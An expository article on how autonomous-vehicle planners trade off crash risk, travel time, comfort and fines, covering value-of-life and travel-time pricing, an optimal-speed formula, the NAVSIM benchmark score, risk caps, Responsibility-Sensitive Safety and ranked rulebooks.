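The table shows how each of the four risks changes with speed for the taxi on its 50 km/h street. The accident row assumes that models of traffic as a whole also apply to a single car.

| Risk | Shape of the curve | Slowing to 40 km/h | Speeding up to 55 km/h | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Rises more and more steeply | 55 to 71% fewer deaths | 49 to 69% more deaths | Good for human traffic on faster roads, mixed for city streets, very thin for automated cars |
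| Lateness | Travel time falls by less and less; the chance of missing a deadline follows an S-curve | 3 minutes longer over 10 km | 1 minute shorter over 10 km | Exact for free-flowing travel time; the probability needs local traffic data and a known deadline |
| Discomfort | Flat on a smooth, straight road; rises with the square of speed in a bend | 2.5 instead of 3.9 m/s² in a 50 m bend | 4.7 instead of 3.9 m/s² in a 50 m bend | Exact for the forces, rough for what passengers tolerate, weakest for motion sickness |
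| Fine | Zero, then one or more steps | No change | From zero to the expected fine, unless the tolerance covers it | The fines are public; the chance of being caught is usually a guess |

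## Setting the weights and computing a speed

Crashes are measured in deaths and injuries, lateness in minutes, discomfort in acceleration, and fines in money. To add these four risks up, a designer has to convert them all into one unit. Transport economists use money when they judge whether a new road or safety rule is worth its cost. Hours would work equally well, because only the ratios between the weights affect the speed.

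### The price of a small risk of death

Economists price the risk of death with the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. The department stresses that this is a price for reductions in risk, not for life as such, and warns that the arithmetic works only for small risks. Few people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk.

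The current American figure is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. The figure comes from studies in which economists estimate how much extra pay workers receive for each extra bit of risk, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones. For the 2013 guidance, the department found fifteen such studies that used a full count of deaths at work. It left out six, including two whose estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million it considered implausibly high, and averaged the other nine. Since then it has only adjusted the average for inflation and rising incomes.

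In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead valued a death by the earnings the person would have brought in, so a retired person's death was valued at almost nothing. The wage method avoids that, but it assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. The department's analysts apply the same figure to everyone, whatever their age or income. In 2013, when the central figure was $9.1 million, they also had to test their results with $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

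Injuries also need a dollar value, or the planner would give them no weight. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (Van Benthem, 2015) values a death at $7.4 million, an incapacitating injury at $319,000, a lesser injury at $78,000 and a crash that only damages property at $7,700. One death therefore counts as much as about 23 incapacitating injuries or 960 crashes that only damage property. The planner can use values like these as separate weights for crashes of different severity.

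### The price of an hour

The value of travel time is the sum a traveller would pay to save an hour. Researchers estimate it by watching people choose between, for example, a toll road and a slower free one, or by asking them to choose between imaginary trips. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) reviews this research and sets the value for local personal trips at half of the median household's hourly income, which was $13.60 in 2015. For travel during paid work, the value is the full hourly cost of employing the traveller, since the employer loses that time.

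The U.S. Department of Transportation says the research is not uniform enough "to eliminate arbitrariness", and it considers any value of travel time from 35 to 60% of income plausible for local personal trips. A worked example in its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses the current value of $21.80 per person per hour and assumes 1.52 people per car, so an hour of the occupants' time is worth about $33 per car. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a higher federal value of $28.20 for personal trips between cities.

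The same worked example compares the costs of delays and deaths at a railway crossing. The crossing holds up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each, and trains have killed seven people there in ten years. At the department's 2024 value of $13.7 million per death, the deaths cost $9.59 million a year, while the delays cost $403,155 a year. Dividing $13.7 million by $21.80, the value of an hour of travel, gives the ratio of the two weights. One death counts as much as 628,000 hours of travel, or about 72 years.

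These values don't fit a self-driving car perfectly. The department values every minute of delay equally and gives no standard value for reliability, so a designer who wants to weigh the chance of missing a train has no official figure to use. The department also notes that saving time is worth less to business travellers who can work on the way. In a driverless car, even the person who would otherwise have driven can work, read or sleep, so time in the car may deserve a lower weight than the official figure, which would lower the best speed.

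### Comfort and fines

The Department of Transportation prices some kinds of discomfort by giving uncomfortable travel time a higher value, though no agency publishes a price for a jolt. It values time spent standing on a bus or train at the full hourly income and time spent sitting at half of it. At 2015 incomes, the time spent on a 15-minute ride was worth $3.40 for a seated passenger and $6.80 for a standing one, so avoiding the discomfort of standing was worth $3.40.

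A taxi company could put a dollar value on roughness the same way, by asking passengers how much longer they would travel for a smooth ride. Suppose a typical passenger prefers a smooth trip of 13 minutes to a jerky one of 12, but would rather have the jerky trip than a smooth one of 14. For this passenger, the roughness is as bad as one to two extra minutes of travel, or 36 to 73 cents at $21.80 an hour. Passengers who are typing would probably give a different answer from those looking out of the window.

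Fines are already in money, but they only transfer it from the payer to the treasury. A sum of the owner's costs should therefore include them, but an economist adding up the costs to society would leave them out.

### The best steady speed

With prices for time and crashes, the best speed follows from a short calculation. Take a smooth, straight road where nobody enforces the limit, so that comfort and fines play no part. Let $T$ be the value of an hour of the car's time, and let $K$ be the expected cost of crashes per kilometre at a reference speed $v_0$. If the crash cost grows with the power $n$ of speed, as in Nilsson's model, the cost of driving one kilometre at speed $v$ is

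$$C(v) = \frac{T}{v} + K\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^n$$

The first term falls as the car speeds up and the second rises. The total is lowest where a small change in speed alters both by the same amount, which is where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{T}{v^2} + \frac{nK}{v_0}\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{n-1} = 0$$

Solving for $v$ gives the best speed:

$$v^* = v_0\left(\frac{T}{nKv_0}\right)^{1/(n+1)}$$

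Suppose an hour is worth $20, crashes cost 10 cents per kilometre at 50 km/h, and $n$ is 4. The fraction in the brackets is then $20 / (4 \times 0.10 \times 50) = 1$, so the best speed is 50 km/h. At that speed, each kilometre costs 40 cents in time and 10 cents in crashes. Driving 1% faster would cut the time cost by about 1% and raise the crash cost by about 4%, and each change is about 0.4 cents. At the best speed, the time cost is $n$ times the crash cost for any choice of weights.

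These round numbers are close to the official ones. At one death per 100 million miles (161 million kilometres) and $13.7 million per death, deaths alone cost 8.5 cents per kilometre. If that is the cost at 50 km/h and an hour is valued at $21.80, the best speed is 52.5 km/h. Including injuries would lower that speed, and a proper calculation would need the death rate for the specific street.

### Large changes in the weights, small changes in speed

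When $n$ is 4, the best speed depends on the fifth root of the weight ratio. Doubling the accident weight therefore lowers the best speed only from 50 to 43.5 km/h, and halving it raises the speed only to 57.4 km/h. To cut the speed to 25 km/h, a designer would have to multiply the accident weight by 32.

| Accident weight | Best speed | Time for 10 km | Expected crash harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 79.2 km/h | 7.6 min | 6.3 times as high |
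| Half | 57.4 km/h | 10.4 min | 74% higher |
| As in the example | 50 km/h | 12 min | – |
| Double | 43.5 km/h | 13.8 min | 43% lower |
| Ten times | 31.5 km/h | 19 min | 84% lower |

This makes disagreements about the weights matter less. If the best speed is 50 km/h with the department's 2013 central value of a statistical life, it is 56 km/h with the low test value and 47 km/h with the high one. The total cost also changes little near the best speed. A kilometre costs 51 cents at 45 or 55 km/h, one cent more than at 50 km/h.

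The last column of the table is less reassuring, because harm grows with the fourth power of speed. If a maker halves the accident weight, the car drives 15% faster and does 74% more harm. The total cost rises much less because the passenger's saved time offsets most of the extra harm, even though that harm may fall on someone else.

The shape of the risk curve matters about as much as the weights. With the same weights, the best speed would be 63 km/h if the power model's exponent were 2, and 48 km/h if it were 5.5. The exponential model with a coefficient of 0.08 again gives 50 km/h, which changes to 44.3 if the accident weight is doubled and 55.9 if it is halved. So the best speed responds weakly to the weights under both models.

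Doubling the value of an hour raises the best speed to 57.4 km/h, just as halving the accident weight does. If most of the harm falls on pedestrians, a planner that adds up the time of everyone on board would drive two passengers 15% faster than one. A planner that used each passenger's own income would drive a rich passenger faster than a poor one past the same children. The Department of Transportation avoids this difference by income on local personal trips by using one national income for everybody.

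### Who pays for the crash

So far, the calculation has included the whole cost of crashes. If half of the harm falls on people outside the car and the planner ignores them, $K$ drops from 10 cents to 5, and the car chooses 57.4 km/h. A planner that counts everyone but values each life half as much would choose the same speed, so an observer who saw only the speed couldn't tell which planner the car used.

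Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983), in *The Optimal Speed Limit*, used this difference to explain why speed limits exist. Drivers weigh the time they save against the fuel they use and the danger to themselves. If their speed also harms others, the speed that is best for them is higher than the speed that is best for society, and a limit can make society better off.

In the example, speeding up from 50 to 57.4 km/h cuts the selfish car's costs by 1.5 cents per kilometre, from 45 to 43.5. Everyone else's costs rise by 3.7 cents, so society loses a net 2.2 cents per kilometre.

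Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the fine is equally large and equally likely at any speed above it. An expected fine of about 1.5 cents per kilometre, such as $150 every 10,200 km, cancels the car's gain from driving at 57.4 km/h instead of 50. A smaller expected fine has no effect on the speed, because slowing to 52 or 53 would not reduce it. The car therefore drives at either 50 or 57.4 km/h, depending on whether the expected fine reaches that level.

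Any tolerance in enforcement weakens the fine. If cameras ignore speeds below 56 km/h, the car can drive just under that speed without being fined. It then gains 1.4 cents, compared with the 1.5 cents it would have gained at 57.4 km/h. Raising the fine to $1,500 would not bring the car back to 50 km/h.

A more exact remedy would be to charge the car for the harm it imposes on others at each speed. In the example, the charge would be 5 cents per kilometre at 50 km/h and 8.7 cents at 57.4 km/h, and the car would choose 50 even without a speed limit. Van Benthem described such a tax but expected speed limits to remain the main tool, because the authorities would need to know each car's speed and the traffic around it. A self-driving car already measures both, so that obstacle is smaller than it was in 2015, but the authorities would still need a reliable estimate of the harm.

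### What speed limits and drivers reveal

The official prices come mostly from wages, incomes and choices between routes. Drivers' speeds provide a separate check, because drivers trade time directly against danger when they choose how fast to go.

In 1987, Congress allowed the states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph (89 to 105 km/h), and forty did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated that speeds rose by 4% and the death rate by 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average wage. A state that accepted this trade must have valued the hours more than the life, so $1.54 million is an upper limit on the value of a statistical life in those states. The Department of Transportation now values a life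 at five times as many hours.

In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone report that speeds and deaths were almost uncorrelated in the raw data. The relationship appeared only when they isolated the effect of the new limit. People slow down in bad weather and at roadworks, so low speeds often go with dangerous conditions. A carmaker that compared crash rates at the different speeds its own cars had chosen would face the same problem.

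A state's decision can be read as a price only if legislators knew what the higher limit would do and followed the wishes of a fairly typical voter. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both plausible, because the National Research Council had published a well-known report on the effects of speed limits in 1984, and no state that raised its limit went back to 55 mph in the following years. Van Benthem is more doubtful. Official documents hardly mentioned non-fatal crashes or pollution, and much of the research on pollution and health did not yet exist. City voters could also enjoy fast rural highways without breathing the exhaust. If legislators overlooked some of the harm or let it fall on other people, the low price is a poor guide to what an informed public would accept.

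The official figure may instead be too high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also estimated the value of the time saved per death for each of 21 states, with results from minus $1.1 million in Arkansas to $9.7 million in Wisconsin. Chance alone could explain that spread. The weighted average was $1.14 million, but the average of the three statistically significant results was $2.31 million. If journals prefer significant results, published estimates of the value of a statistical life will be too high, and the department's figure is an average of published estimates. In the example, halving the value would raise the best speed to 57.4 km/h.

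Van Benthem studied the same change in California, Oregon and Washington, along with further increases in 1996, and separated the driver's costs from everyone else's. He compared highways whose limits rose with similar ones nearby whose limits stayed the same. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph, crashes by 9 to 15% and fatal crashes by 34 to 60%. When a driver or passenger died in a single-vehicle crash, he counted the death as the driver's own cost. He counted a pedestrian's death as a cost to others, and divided the cost of a crash between several vehicles equally among them.

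On this accounting, driving faster was worthwhile for drivers who valued their own lives at less than $6.0 million. For society, the higher limit was worthwhile only if a life was valued at less than $0.9 to $2.0 million, depending on whether the sum included the uncertain effects of pollution on adults' health. Van Benthem concluded that the best limit was somewhat below 55 mph. The official value of a life at the time was $7.4 million in the same dollars. A driver who used that figure would not have sped up, but many drivers probably put a lower value on their own safety.

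Pollution accounts for much of the gap between what is best for drivers and what is best for society. When van Benthem counted only deaths in crashes, the higher limit was worthwhile for society if a life was valued at up to $5.1 million, fairly close to the drivers' own threshold. About half of the total social cost he estimated came from the health effects of exhaust on adults, infants and unborn children. An electric robotaxi emits no exhaust, so its private and social best speeds on an empty highway would be closer together. In a city, pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the harm, which widens the gap between the two speeds again.

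His results also depend heavily on the value of time. He valued an hour at the full average after-tax wage. With the Department of Transportation's lower values, the drivers' threshold fell from $6.0 million to $2.4 million, and society's fell almost to zero.

Drivers' own speeds give some support to the lower values. Van Benthem cites a study by Wolff, who found that people slow down when petrol becomes more expensive and inferred that they value an hour at 54% of the average wage. But *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* describes a "time saving bias" that leads many drivers to overestimate the time they save and to drive faster than is best even for themselves. A maker who copied human speeds would copy that mistake, even though a car's planner can calculate travel times correctly.

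### Can a life and an hour share a scale?

Many people would reject this whole exercise because they believe a life and an hour are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. On this view, a figure such as 628,000 hours per death doesn't estimate anything, even roughly. Bontempi takes the objection seriously and notes that it applies to much of ethics, such as weighing a patient's life against the cost of treatment.

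The usual reply is that any driving speed implies a rate of exchange between travel time and risk of death, and someone who refused to make that trade at all would have to leave the cars parked. Suppose a fleet drives at 50 km/h with one death per 161 million kilometres, and deaths grow with the fourth power of speed. If it slowed down slightly, its passengers would lose about 800,000 hours for every death prevented. An owner who knows this and keeps the fleet at 50 is choosing not to give up 800,000 hours of passengers' time to prevent one death. At 57.4 km/h the rate is 400,000 hours, and at the 125,000 hours that the states accepted in 1987, the same fleet would drive at about 73 km/h. None of these calculations requires a price in dollars.

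Bontempi extends the reply to people who only use a car. Suppose a maker trains a car on empty desert roads in Arizona, and someone uses it in the crowded centre of Naples. Bontempi argues that if this user is content with how the car drives, she is implicitly putting a lower weight on human life than the designers intended, because the same driving is more dangerous in Naples.

The reply shows that a maker can't avoid the comparison by not writing it down. But it establishes less than Bontempi's example suggests. The driver in Naples may not know how much more dangerous the car is there, or may have no other car to choose. In either case, her acceptance tells us little about her values. The same is true of drivers who speed because they overestimate the time they save. A rate of exchange describes what a choice does, and people can be horrified to learn the rate their own choices imply.

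The reply also doesn't prove that there is one correct rate. Philosophers often make this point with the small-improvement argument. Imagine a person who has thought carefully about driving at 40 or 50 km/h past a school and finds neither speed better. If the two were equally good, any small advantage, such as a route that made the faster trip one second shorter, would settle the matter. Yet the person may well remain undecided. In that case the judgement isn't based on a precise scale, even though the car still needs a number. The person could reasonably accept a range of weights, and the fifth root makes the resulting range of speeds much narrower. If the highest acceptable accident weight is ten times the lowest, with the example's weight in the middle, the best speed lies between 40 and 63 km/h, which rules out 80 but doesn't settle the choice between 40 and 50.

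The most serious difficulty is that the $14.2 million figure doesn't settle whether one person may save time by endangering another who hasn't agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return. The workers in the wage studies received extra pay for the risks they ran, so the figure measures what people give up to make themselves safer. A planner that applies the full figure to a pedestrian's risk avoids the mistake of a car that favors its passengers, but the pedestrian still has no say in how that risk is traded against the passengers' time.

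## Choosing between a weighted sum, hard limits and ranked rules

A planner does not have to add up its costs. It can also reject every plan above a certain level of danger, or put its aims in order and use the lower ones only to break ties. To compare these methods, suppose the robotaxi on the 50 km/h street is 25 m from a row of parked vans that runs for 200 m. A pedestrian could step out between any two of them. The planner considers four speeds:

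| Speed past the vans | Serious injuries per billion passes | Time for the 200 m | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 140 | 13.1 s | none |
| 50 km/h | 100 | 14.4 s | none |
| 40 km/h | 40 | 18.0 s | 1.4 m/s² |
| 30 km/h | 15 | 24.0 s | 2.5 m/s² |

The injury figures are invented, but they change with speed about as steeply as in the averaged stopping example. The last column gives the braking the car needs to reach its new speed before the first van. Only slowing to 30 km/h requires braking above the comfortable range.

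### The weighted sum

A weighted sum might count each m/s² of braking as one second of travel and one serious injury as 50 million seconds, or about 13,900 hours. That is close to the 14,600 hours implied by van Benthem's price for an incapacitating injury and the official value of $21.80 per hour. At 50 km/h, expected injuries then add 5 seconds, for a total of 19.4 seconds. The total is 20.1 at 55 km/h, 21.4 at 40 and 27.3 at 30, so the car drives at 50, which has the lowest total.

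The car drives at 40 if the designer doubles the accident weight and at 55 if the designer halves it. These changes are larger than the fifth root would give because the planner has only four speeds to choose from.

The weighted sum is simple and always gives an answer, but it lets enough saved time outweigh any amount of danger. Suppose the street is jammed and the car could save ten minutes by driving along the pavement. At 50 million seconds per injury, each second saved offsets an injury risk of 20 in a billion, so ten minutes offset a risk of 12,000 in a billion, which is 120 times the risk of passing the vans at 50 km/h.

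Raising the accident weight is a clumsy way to keep the car off the pavement. If the pavement carries a risk of 2,000 in a billion, the weight must exceed 300 million seconds, and the car would then also pass every such row of vans at 30 km/h. A designer can avoid this by treating the pavement separately from the weighted sum.

### A score that multiplies and adds

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a widely used benchmark that does so. A planner receives sensor data from a moment of recorded driving and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then gives the path a score between 0 and 1:

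$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

- $N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- $D$ is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- $P$ is the car's progress, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve.
- $T$ is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
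- $C$ is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

A car that mounts the pavement scores zero, however much time it saves. The terms inside the brackets still trade off against each other. A plan with full progress that fails the time-to-collision test scores 7/12, the same as a plan that is safe and comfortable but makes no progress. The test is also lenient, because a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m in 0.9 seconds, while the taxi in the stopping example needed 20.7 m to stop.

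The score does not reward the taxi for slowing down for the vans. In a recording where nobody steps out, all four speeds pass both multipliers and the time-to-collision test. If all four are also comfortable enough and the reference planner drives at 50 km/h, then driving at 50 scores 1, 40 scores 0.92 and 30 scores 0.83. Driving at 55 also scores 1, because progress is capped at 1 and no term covers the speed limit. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they built terms for the speed limit and driving direction, but left them out because of technical problems or because the terms made little difference.

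Averaging over scenes lets a planner make up for safety failures with extra progress, which the multipliers prevent within a single scene. If a planner makes five percentage points more progress in every scene, its average rises by 2.1 points out of 100, enough to offset a score of zero in about two scenes out of a hundred. The human drivers in the recordings average 94.8 points and lose nearly all of the remaining points on progress. The benchmark leaves out scenes where the human scored below 80. A planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) averages 94.6. It sometimes fails the safety tests but makes up for that by making more progress than the humans.

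The benchmark's weights also affect how some planners drive. The planner in *Driving on Registers* uses them to score its candidate paths before it picks one. According to *NAVSIM*, the weights are robust because the top three entries in its 2024 contest would keep their ranks if every term counted equally. That result covers only the rankings, and a planner that used equal weights to choose its path could still drive differently.

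*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) extended the score with multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights. The terms in the brackets are now progress and time to collision, with a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two comfort tests, with a weight of 2 each. Progress therefore makes up 31% of the bracket, down from 42%, and comfort 25%, up from 17%. The new score also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. This avoids penalizing a planner for briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but it also excuses violations where the human drove badly. The score still has no term for the speed limit. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) uses the extended score as a main measure.

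### A cap on risk

A hard limit rules out some plans before the planner compares the rest. Suppose the taxi must stay below 50 serious injuries per billion passes, and only the plans for 40 and 30 km/h do. The taxi then chooses whichever of the two has the lower total of time and braking, which is 40 km/h.

Each cap has the same effect on this choice as some range of accident weights:

| Speed chosen | Cap, in injuries per billion passes | Accident weight, in millions of seconds per injury |
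|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 140 or more | below 33 |
| 50 km/h | 100 to 139 | 33 to 83 |
| 40 km/h | 40 to 99 | 83 to 284 |
| 30 km/h | 15 to 39 | above 284 |
| none | below 15 | – |

The cap therefore implies a weight. Lowering it from 100 to 50 prevents 60 injuries per billion passes, but the passenger loses 5 seconds per pass (3.6 for travel and 1.4 for the braking). A designer who considers that worthwhile values preventing an injury at 83 million seconds or more.

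The methods give different results when more time is at stake. With a cap of 50, the car stays off the pavement whether driving on it would save ten minutes or an hour. But a plan gets no credit for being safer than the cap requires. With a cap of 150, the taxi would drive at 55 km/h, nearly reaching the cap, to save 1.3 seconds. A designer can avoid this by keeping an accident term in the sum that ranks the plans within the cap.

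The designer must also decide what the cap applies to. If the planner checks the row of vans as two stretches of 100 m and allows 50 injuries per billion on each, 50 km/h meets the cap, because the risk on each stretch is exactly 50. Likewise, a cap on each manoeuvre does little to limit the risk of a whole trip, since a car can make hundreds of manoeuvres that each fall just below it.

Nobody has settled how high such a cap should be. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* calls it the "maximum acceptable risk" and leaves the value to public debate, suggesting the danger of today's human driving as a first indication. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that European rules have the manufacturer define the criteria for acceptable risk.

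### A minimum distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, limits distance instead of probability. Its rules describe how a car must behave so that it is never to blame for a crash, although other drivers can still hit it. A car that follows another must keep at least this gap:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

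Here $v$ is the following car's speed, $\rho$ is its response time, and $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front. The gap must be large enough to prevent a crash in the worst case, where the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at $B$, while the following car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b$.

Suppose the taxi is 20 m behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b$ is 4 m/s² and $B$ is 8 m/s², the taxi needs a gap of 29 m at 55 km/h, 23 m at 50 km/h, 12 m at 40 km/h and 3 m at 30 km/h. It can therefore choose only 40 or 30 km/h, and with the original weights it picks 40 km/h.

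If the designer assumes that the taxi will brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the gap needed at 50 km/h falls from 23 m to 11 m. All four speeds then qualify, and the taxi drives at 50 again. The braking assumption has the same effect as a weight, even though the formula contains none. Setting it low delays the taxi in every queue of traffic, while setting it high leaves too little room on a wet road.

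### When no plan qualifies

A cap of 10 injuries per billion rules out all four speeds past the vans, but the car still has to do something. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that sorts plans into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level that contains any. When no plan is fully valid, the planner drops comfort and travel time from its cost function and minimises only danger. Past the vans, it would choose 30 km/h.

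If stopping were also a candidate, the planner would choose it. The vans would be just as dangerous a minute later, so the taxi would stay stopped. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it is why any cap has to allow some danger. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car whose gap is too short must brake at $b$ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again.

A legal speed limit is easier to satisfy, because a car can nearly always slow down. But slowing down is not always safer. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Both obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic could increase the risk of a crash. A hard limit would keep the car to 65 even when that is more dangerous.

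### Ranked rules

With ranked rules, the car can break a less important rule to keep a more important one. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a plan violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rule can cover a legal duty or a preference, such as a smooth ride. For any two rules, either one has priority, they rank equally, or they are incomparable. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule.

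Suppose the taxi's rulebook ranks injuries first, then the speed limit, then travel time and finally braking. The taxi drives at 30 km/h, because 15 injuries per billion passes is fewer than 40. It would still choose 30 km/h if that prevented only one injury per trillion passes and took an hour longer. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk of injury, so the lower rules would rarely affect the choice.

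Wongpiromsarn solves this with a threshold for each rule. If $\rho$ is the plan's risk under a rule and $\gamma$ is the threshold, the violation becomes

$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\; 0)$$

All plans below the threshold count as equally good on that rule. With a threshold of 50 injuries per billion, 40 and 30 km/h tie on injuries and on the speed limit, and 40 wins on travel time. With a threshold of 150, all four speeds tie on injuries, the speed limit rules out 55, and 50 wins. Every plan exceeds a threshold of 10, but 30 km/h wins by exceeding it the least, so no separate fallback is necessary.

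The choices past the vans are almost the same as with a cap, because no two important rules conflict there. On the highway, crash avoidance conflicts with the speed limit when driving at 65 mph would push the car's crash risk above the threshold. The car then speeds up if crash avoidance ranks higher, and stays at 65 if the speed limit does.

### Measuring an uncertain risk

A planner that uses thresholds also has to turn many possible outcomes into one number. Wongpiromsarn shows how much this matters using the example of a car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 m ahead. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or move over by one metre at the same speed.

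In this example, people are more likely to step into the road if the car slows, because they may think it is letting them cross. Using invented figures, the chance that someone steps out is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed, 1% if it slows gently and 2% if it brakes hard. The violation is measured as the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Violation if someone steps out | Expected value | Worst case | Average of the worst 1% |
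|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 225 | 0.225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Slow gently | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average over all outcomes, while conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen share of the worst ones. Slowing gently has an expected value almost eight times as bad as keeping speed, because it makes a collision ten times as likely. Its worst case is better, because the impact is slower. Conditional value at risk is better for keeping speed when it covers the worst 1% of outcomes, but better for slowing when it covers less than about the worst 0.13%.

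Wongpiromsarn ranks avoiding pedestrians first and staying in the lane second. Traffic flow and comfort come last and are not ranked against each other. The car keeps its speed if the top rule allows a collision probability of up to 0.1%, slows gently if the rule instead allows worst-case harm of up to 200, and brakes to a stop if it allows no worst-case harm. These choices assume that the lane rule allows no drift. If it allows a metre of drift, the car moves over instead in the last two cases.

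The impact figures are for a car that keeps following its plan even after someone steps out. A planner that updates ten times a second would brake, so the first two plans would cause less harm than in the example. But the reversal between average and worst case doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It can happen whenever a precaution makes a collision milder but more likely.

### Ranked rules in a simulated merge

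In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn tests the approach on a car that merges between two others at 15 m/s. The top rule is to avoid collisions. The lower rules are to avoid forcing the rear car to brake hard, keep a three-second gap, and keep the ride comfortable. The planner tries each merge against 200 simulated versions of the other drivers, some of whom react late or not at all. It scores collisions by the average of the worst 5% of cases, and braking and gaps by the average of the worst 10%.

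The algorithm divides the possible merges into regions and assumes a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar merges. With a few samples, it can discard regions that cannot contain the best merge. It does this for the top rule, then repeats the search within the remaining regions for each lower rule in order.

The first plan exceeded the threshold for the rear car's braking by 0.28 m/s², and its comfort violation was 0.60. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a plan that met the first three thresholds and reduced the comfort violation to 0.40. That time excludes the roughly 370 risk evaluations per run, each of which used the simulated drivers. Wongpiromsarn suggests using a neural network to estimate these risks in a real car. The algorithm's guarantees depend on the assumed maximum rate, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from samples and then increased as a precaution.

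The thresholds in this test matter as much as the order of the rules. The gap rule sets a target of three seconds but allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, so the average gap in those cases can be as short as one second. The collision rule allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm between the cars in the worst 5% of cases. With 200 simulations, the worst 5% is ten cases, so a merge could still satisfy the top rule if one simulation ended in a collision with a 15 cm overlap and the other nine had no overlap.

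Ranked rules also use weights when rules share a rank. To compare the comfort of different merges, Wongpiromsarn adds excess acceleration and excess curvature, using a weight of 1.

### Minimising risk first

A simpler way to rank two aims is to optimise them in turn. Wang and Gerdts (2022), in *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles*, first find the path with the lowest total risk, $J_1^*$. Among all paths with a risk of at most $J_1^* + \varepsilon$, they then choose the one that needs the least steering. The small tolerance $\varepsilon$ helps the computer find a solution.

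Past the vans, the first step would choose 30 km/h, with 15 injuries per billion. A second step that minimised travel time could raise the speed only if the tolerance was at least 25 per billion. A small tolerance therefore produces almost the same behaviour as a strict ranking, and a large one works like a threshold.

Wang and Gerdts still need weights for the risk itself. They assign 40 points to pedestrians, 30 to trucks, 20 to cars and 10 to trees and road shoulders, then multiply each weight by the car's speed and square the result. Squaring makes a pedestrian count four times as much as a car and sixteen times as much as a tree. They stress that these values are only for illustration.

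They tested the method in simulation on a car entering a crowded junction at 20 m/s, with every obstacle standing still. Compared with minimising risk alone, adding the second step gave smoother steering on a similar path, at a slightly higher risk. The path changed far more when they represented the two queues of pedestrians as rectangles instead of circles, and the car went through the gap between the queues.

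### An early planner that combined the methods

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, combined the three methods in 2022. Its planner uses ranked validity levels, sets a hard limit on acceptable risk, and compares the valid plans with a weighted sum. The paper was an early attempt to turn the recommendations of a European Commission expert group into a working planner.

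The planner calculates the expected harm to each road user. It estimates severity from the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and the point of impact, but not from anyone's age or sex. Besides the maximum acceptable risk, the planner applies four principles:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average expected harm across all road users.
- The equality principle minimises the differences in expected harm between them.
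- The maximin principle minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to someone who causes the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, though never zero weight.

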